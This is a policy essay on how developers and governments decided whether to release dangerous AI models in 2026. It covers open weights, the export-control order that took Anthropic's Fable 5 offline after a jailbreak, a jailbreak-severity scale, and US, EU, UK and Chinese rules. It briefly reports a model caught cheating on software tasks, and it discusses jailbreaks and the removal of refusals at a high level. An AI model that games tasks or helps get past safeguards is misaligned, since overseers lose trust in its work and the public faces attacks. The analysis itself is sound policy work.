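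The filtering still limits an open-weight model after it is downloaded, which is an important advantage. Someone with suitable data could try to teach the model the missing skills, although gpt-oss improved little when OpenAI's researchers gave it extra hacking practice. Defenders who download the model also get a slightly weaker tool.

Alibaba did not release the weights of its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026) reports that the company claims performance to match Anthropic and OpenAI. The reason for withholding the weights was probably commercial, since Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller ones, and a company that sells access to its best model has little reason to give it away. Keeping the weights also lets Alibaba monitor how people use Qwen4-Max, add safeguards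 and close accounts.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers who want to release a dangerous model often argue as follows:

1. A rival will soon release an equally capable model.
2. The rival's safeguards will be no better.
3. Holding back will therefore prevent almost no harm, and the public will lose a useful tool.

The first premise has held up well. The Brown students matched GPT-2 within six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the Mythos class within seven. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a delay of several months can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose an unrestricted release would cause 100 extra successful attacks a month, and a rival will release an equivalent model in five months. Waiting until then would prevent 500 attacks. If defenders used the time to repair half the flaws that matter, the later rate would also fall to 50 attacks a month.

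In April, Anthropic accepted the first premise but drew the opposite conclusion. It expected other developers to catch up soon, so it wanted defenders to start repairs immediately.

The argument is stronger for Abliteration because anyone could already download GLM-5.3 and try to remove its refusals. The start-up's product offered little to criminals who had the skill and hardware to do this themselves, but more to people who lacked either. The Grok scandal showed how many more people will misuse a tool once it is easy to use.

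Whether the second premise is true depends on the developer's own choice as well as its rivals'. If several companies each release a model because they expect the others to, the first to do so makes the others' prediction true. They might all have waited if each had expected the others to wait.

### "Release early so that society learns"

Supporters of early release assume that people learn to handle a technology mainly by using it. They also assume that early models are too weak to do much damage, and that what people learn from them will apply to stronger models.

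GPT-2 fits the second assumption well because it gave researchers months to study machine-written text while the text was still poor. Astra does not, because OpenAI rated it at the company's highest danger level for hacking before the public had used it.

A developer can also learn from a restricted release. Anthropic learned from scientists' complaints where Fable 5's biology safeguards were too broad, and two months later it corrected many of the errors. It could do so because the model was still on its own servers. Moonshot can learn just as much from complaints about Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can apply the lessons only to its next model.

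Developers can learn early and more safely by practising on a weaker model. In April Anthropic planned to introduce its new safeguards with an Opus model that did not pose the same level of risk as Mythos Preview, and to improve them there. OpenAI went further in its gpt-oss study by having researchers act as attackers before it released the weights. Both approaches provide some of the experience that supporters of early release want, at much less risk.

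Developers learn some lessons from accidents, which may harm other people. The attack on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be involved, led OpenAI to isolate its training systems better and gave it a valuable new test.

### "Defenders first"

OpenAI now calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage. The argument for giving defenders the best model first assumes that they can use it to fix weaknesses, that the developer can tell them from attackers, and that defenders will finish enough repairs before attackers get a similar model.

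Project Glasswing supports the first premise. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid most of the difficulty with the second by starting with well-known organisations, but this excludes capable people whom nobody vouches for. Abliteration cites defenders' needs but drops the second premise, so its argument becomes one for giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time. Zhang cites early polling of experts suggesting that this may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

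The third premise has held only in part. By 2 November, maintainers had released fixes for 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Two days later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The head start still helped, because maintainers had made several hundred repairs and companies such as Microsoft were fixing their own products. But developers should base the length of a restricted period on how fast people can repair flaws. Anthropic opened its model to the public, through Fable 5, when its classifiers were ready. The classifiers mattered because most of the flaws had not yet been repaired.

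### "Safeguards before access"

Under this argument, a developer should build the protection first, test it, and give people access only if it works. The argument holds only if the developer can measure the protection, the protection lasts after release, and the developer will actually wait if the results are bad.

Developers can measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests, but the results are easy to misread. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs its other safeguards, which include classifiers, account monitoring and stricter limits on users it considers risky.

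Developers can keep updating a model's safeguards while they control the model. Anthropic could therefore respond to Amazon's jailbreak with a new classifier, but Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 and could not stop Abliteration from selling an altered version. For open weights, "safeguards before access" has to mean safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded, and Moonshot's experience with filtered training data suggests that these are still weak.

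GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will delay a release. Zhang notes that it is unclear whether safety policies would hold under pressure. This case only partly resolves that doubt, because OpenAI already had a strong model on sale. A harder test would come if a rival had just taken the lead and OpenAI's only competing model failed the safety tests.

### What written policies say about rivals

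Companies' safety policies share many elements, including promises to stop development if dangerous abilities appear before adequate protections do, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some companies have qualified their promises in case a competitor is less careful.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that applies if another leading developer releases a system with High or Critical ability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then loosen the requirements for its own models in that field. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

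OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach. The company has been preparing a replacement since August, but its list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November, *Safety*, includes no new framework.

The table compares OpenAI's clause with the 2025 clauses of its two main American competitors, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

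| Company | What it may do if rivals are less careful | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower the safeguards it requires in the field concerned | Confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Lower its required safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would be small | Acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate |
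| Google DeepMind | Let its use of the recommended protections depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No specific conditions |

OpenAI's conditions were the most exact. Anthropic's did more to address the underlying problem because they required the company to ask for a law that would also bind the careless rival. Google DeepMind's wording was the loosest. The company reasoned that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. For example, guarding a model's weights against theft does little good if a thief can get an equally good model elsewhere.

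In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That fear is reasonable, but acting on it makes the company's strongest promises depend on what its competitors do.

After OpenAI published its clause, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race to the bottom was speeding up, and the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that competitive pressure drove OpenAI's decisions more than safety did, Goldman and Kahn reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments on testing altered models, in another part of the document, but was glad overall that it had published an update.

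### How one release could loosen the rules of others

OpenAI's condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet after a rival releases a dangerous model, because the release raises the baseline against which the company measures any added danger. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does little if the rival has almost no protection.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous hacking requests, and a rival publishes an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 40% and still be more protective than the rival, but the share of dangerous requests that got through would rise from 1% to 60%. A third developer with the same clause could compare itself with the original rival and also choose 40%. Customers could then get help with an attack from three developers, and a developer that had promised to keep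 up with the industry's usual protections would be held to a weaker standard.

Another gap is that the clause doesn't require the rival's model to be as capable as OpenAI's. A rival's model at the High level could trigger the clause even if OpenAI's own model were at the Critical level. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from treating the two as equal, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

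Rivals' releases can also affect a decision even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. Its internal safety advisers consider what others have deployed whenever they decide whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not repeat, for these ordinary assessments, the requirement that OpenAI's safeguards be stronger than the rival's.

So far OpenAI has not done what the critics feared. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 days before OpenAI launched Astra, with safeguards that Anthropic's researchers could usually defeat. That arguably gave OpenAI grounds to use the clause, but OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and did not rely on Z.ai's actions to explain the launch. However, Astra was the stronger model, so a comparison with GLM-5.3 would have been a poor excuse. OpenAI would face much more pressure to use the clause if an unrestricted model outperformed its own, because customers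 would have a reason to leave.

It is sensible to loosen some restrictions after a rival's release. If anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, blocking customers from looking for the same flaws protects almost nobody. Anthropic made a limited change of this kind in September, when it let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities but not write exploits. OpenAI could narrow its clause in the same way, by relaxing only the blocks on skills that the rival's model has made available and reviewing the change before each new release.

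Many employees of leading AI companies doubt that any one company can resist the competition alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 of them, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down by itself. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common tests and incident reports. Shared standards would give careful developers less reason to make exceptions to their own rules because of careless rivals, but a voluntary standard would not bind a company like Abliteration, whose selling point is that its product doesn't refuse requests.

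## How have governments decided what to allow?

A government can bind companies that ignore voluntary standards, but until 2026 the United States mostly chose not to. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. NTIA wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

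The second Trump administration was more enthusiastic. Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that start-ups and researchers would not depend on a closed supplier and partly so that American models would become the world's standard. The plan left the decision about each release to the developer.

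NTIA's conclusion suited the models of 2024, when the best downloadable ones could do little that worried security agencies. The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos Preview.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public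 may wait longer.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. It also points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for officials to reply, and lets them share results with developers only "as appropriate". A company could learn that its model is covered without learning why, and would have few ways to challenge the decision.

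The test covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would not meet the order's definition, although earlier releases have raised both concerns.

Thirty days is long enough to test a model but not to repair every flaw it finds, as Project Glasswing's backlog shows. To speed up repairs, the order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and directed the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

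The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump couldn't have imposed it anyway unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one. But this part of the order did not mention export controls, as Wilson Sonsini points out, and the Commerce Department used them ten days later.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday the government had a report from Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard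 Lutnick arrived in the early evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the licence requirement the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

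Officials gave several reasons:

- They believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026), and were not persuaded that other models could do the same.
- They thought Anthropic had been uncooperative. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in remarks to Politico that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes.
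- They were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, though it was unclear which organisation had gained access or how.

Some people suspected a grudge, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Tom's Hardware reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks denied any connection and said the company had refused to fix the flaw.

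Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

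Anthropic's own later tests supported it on the central point. The company found that every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The tests covered only the examples in the report, so they don't show what the same technique might have produced with harder code. But the government did not publish any evidence that the technique had produced something worse.

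Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. If Fable 5 really gave dangerous help to anyone who used the bypass, American criminals could get that help as easily as foreign ones. The order protected the public from both only because Anthropic could not quickly tell American users from foreign ones. A company that did verify nationality could have complied with the order and left the flaw open to every American customer.

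### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A 2018 law lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its own regulations let it tell a company that a specific export needs a licence.

It is less clear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Fable 5 stays on Anthropic's computers, and customers abroad receive only its answers. Specialists told the Miami Herald that export rules don't control this kind of remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the department could have treated the answers as the export, but notes that the letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled information in their output. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented.

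Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government withdrew the order after 18 days, leaving the legal doubts unresolved. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for official tests. In another letter, described in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with the government on future releases.

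### Rating a jailbreak

The two sides disagreed partly about how serious the flaw was, and they had no common way to measure it. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates jailbreaks for hacking from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds the scores to get a level.

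| Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Expert-level results that existing tools can't provide |
| How broad is the gain? | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| How easy is it to use? | It works within a try or two and needs little skill with AI models |
| How easy is it to find? | The technique is public, or simple enough that it might as well be |

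If a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, an assessor can raise the final level for special reasons, such as a flaw that will take a long time to repair, but cannot lower it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would probably have rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials who thought the technique unlocked dangerous skills would have rated it higher. The scale alone would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have let both sides test it by giving the same code to other public models, which testers can do in days.

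The ratings also depend on what other models can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. For the same reason, if someone released a much stronger model without restrictions, a jailbreak of any weaker model would barely help an attacker. Ratings across the industry would fall even though the danger had risen. Officials would need a separate measure of what unrestricted models can do to judge how much danger the public faces.

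### GPT-5.6

The government influenced OpenAI's next release without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress.

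OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The delay was short, and the government had a plausible reason for it. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials had the same worries about hacking as with Anthropic's models. It also reports that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested this way.

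Critics on the left and right concluded from the two cases that the system isn't really voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes it as an involuntary licensing scheme. I think that is right for a closed company that wants good relations with Washington, but not for developers the government has decided not to review.

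A secret system is also open to political abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. It does not report that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did. The free-market James Madison Institute worries that an administration could use a process meant to prevent attacks to demand concessions in return for approval, including limits on what a model may say.

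### The August framework

The administration finished the framework for voluntary reviews by early August and showed it to more than ten companies at the White House on 4 August. Most public information about it comes from people who attended or were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, the government must limit which employees can use it, and detailed logs must record who does. Officials asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, which makes the results more useful than tests of an early draft.

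Open models are exempt from the framework, which also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to models made by American companies. Foreign developers are unlikely to volunteer for review.

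The White House gave no public reason, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two. The first is that people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so reviewing them would achieve little. The second is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open-weight models to compete with cheap Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said he wants the whole world to prefer American open-source AI.

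The first reason is weak because the order's classified test measures how well a model can hack, which matters more if its safeguards are easy to remove. Reviewers could tell a developer that its weights were too dangerous to publish, or give hospitals and software companies a month's warning, but only if the review took place before release. The exemption leaves out the models for which an early test would be most useful.

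The second reason is stronger. If American companies stopped publishing weights, people who wanted an open-weight model could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 instead. These models have similar abilities, but Washington has much less influence over their developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought that the treatment of open models might help Chinese developers.

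But a voluntary test lasting up to 30 days would not stop American companies from competing, because it would delay a release by less time than open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones. The government could also limit reviews to the few open-weight models that score near the top of its hacking test, which would exempt almost every small developer.

The administration may come to accept this. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that on the day of the August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

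Keeping the framework's text private gives large companies an advantage. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had shown it to the largest companies but mostly not to smaller or open-source developers. A small company approaching the threshold needs to know how to prepare. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to score well or badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who must protect a model during a review. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework itself isn't classified.

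The White House had still not published the text as of 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act sets public rules that apply before anyone misuses a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that leading models passed some time ago. The developer of such a model must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act exempts most free open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they offer the model there.

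Developers do not need permission before releasing a model in the EU. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US government had no established legal power of this kind and had to improvise one in June.

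The original developer's duties might not apply to a business like Abliteration that only removes a model's safeguards, even though its version is more dangerous. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that alters a model as its new provider only if the alteration takes more than about a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer would at least have had to consider, before release, that somebody might remove the safeguards.

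Britain relies on voluntary testing. AISI has examined leading models before release and publishes some of the most useful measurements of their hacking skills, but it can't order a developer to delay a release. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Until it introduces them, AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and most of the strongest closed models come from American companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it's unclear whether foreign governments can be "trusted partners" under the American framework. If they can't, Britain may get access to new models later than it does now.

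In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion. This in effect lets the state veto such a service, and officials focus much of their attention on its political content. The rules apply to services for people in mainland China. They don't clearly cover developers that publish weights for download worldwide, and they didn't prevent Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 or Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese model can therefore have few restrictions on hacking outside China even if its political content is tightly restricted at home.

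### Bills in Congress

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though it doesn't let the state block a release. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI has also proposed a federal law (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from the week Obernolte and Trahan published theirs would create a national framework and temporarily override some state laws.

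The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Trahan also sponsors, would put oversight of leading models under civilian control. At present, the NSA decides which models are covered. Trahan argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan (2026) reported. An AI Kill Switch Act is also before Congress. The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts at the problem. It wants the president to have a clear but temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress.

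The companies disagree about what a federal law should do. Their positions in August appear in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the White House meeting:

| Company or group | What it wanted in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One national standard that replaces state laws, after the main states have passed similar ones |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, independent evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models; no override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong |
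| Google | An industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary safety audits |
| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | No early restrictions on open-weight models themselves |

Each position suits the company's business to some extent. Nvidia sells chips used to run open-weight models, while Anthropic competes with those models.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would override some state laws, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise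 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A court hearing would protect companies from the kind of order that Anthropic received in June. But the government would find it hard to show that a new model poses an "imminent" threat, since an attack may come months after the release. If the company planned to publish the weights, the government would also have to win before publication. A short automatic pause, followed quickly by a hearing where the government must justify a longer one, would protect the company nearly as well without letting the weights out in the meantime.

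Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improved the prospects for a law. They take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong legislation has become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Those could make the August framework public even if the White House doesn't publish it.

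Bills that haven't passed will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump would also have to sign any new law, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. His administration has shown that it will restrain a closed model, but it has so far protected open ones. Democrats may therefore find it easier to persuade him to sign a law on reviewing closed models than one that covers downloadable models.

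### What could each government do tomorrow?

If a model clearly stronger than Fable 5.2 appeared tomorrow with few restrictions, a government's options would depend on where the developer was and whether people could download the model.

| | Closed model from a domestic company | Open-weight model from a domestic company | Download from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ask for a delay or use export controls again | Ask for a delay; any order would have to come before publication | Restrict American companies that host or use it |
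| European Union | Demand tests and safeguards, then restrict or withdraw it | The same, but without recalling copies | The same duties, if the developer offers it in Europe, but harder enforcement |
| United Kingdom | Test it if the company agrees, and ask for changes | The same | Test the published weights and warn people |
| China | Refuse or withdraw permission for a public service | Press the developer not to publish | Block websites and public services that offer it |

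The United States could act fastest against a closed model. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 about nine hours after the government's ultimatum. But that speed depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and a company that doubted the government's legal power might keep its model online and go to court.

The same response would fail for a model that people can download. The order came when Fable 5 had been public for three days, and people download the larger gpt-oss model about 300,000 times in that period. Export controls also generally don't apply to software that is already public, so an order would have to reach an American developer before it published the weights. The August framework doesn't give the government early access to such a model, although developers can still offer it.

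The administration has considered several measures against Chinese models since last year. It could put a developer on the Entity List, which cuts companies off from American trade unless they have a licence. It could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches, or it could formally advise against using the models. These steps would keep a dangerous model out of many offices and off the main American hosting services, but they would do little to stop a ransomware gang in another country from using it.

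Europe's powers are clearest over a careless developer that does business there. A fine of 3% of turnover would worry Moonshot or Meta more than it would worry an anonymous group that uploads weights and has no European customers. Withdrawing a model from the European market also wouldn't protect a European hospital from an attacker elsewhere who already had a copy.

Once a model is public, every government has to rely on defence. American agencies could use the new clearinghouse to decide which flaws to repair first, and AISI could measure within days what the model can do. Both would have more time if they received the weights a month before release. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 can require a large developer to assess the dangers of an open-weight model, but neither requires the developer to give defenders an early copy.
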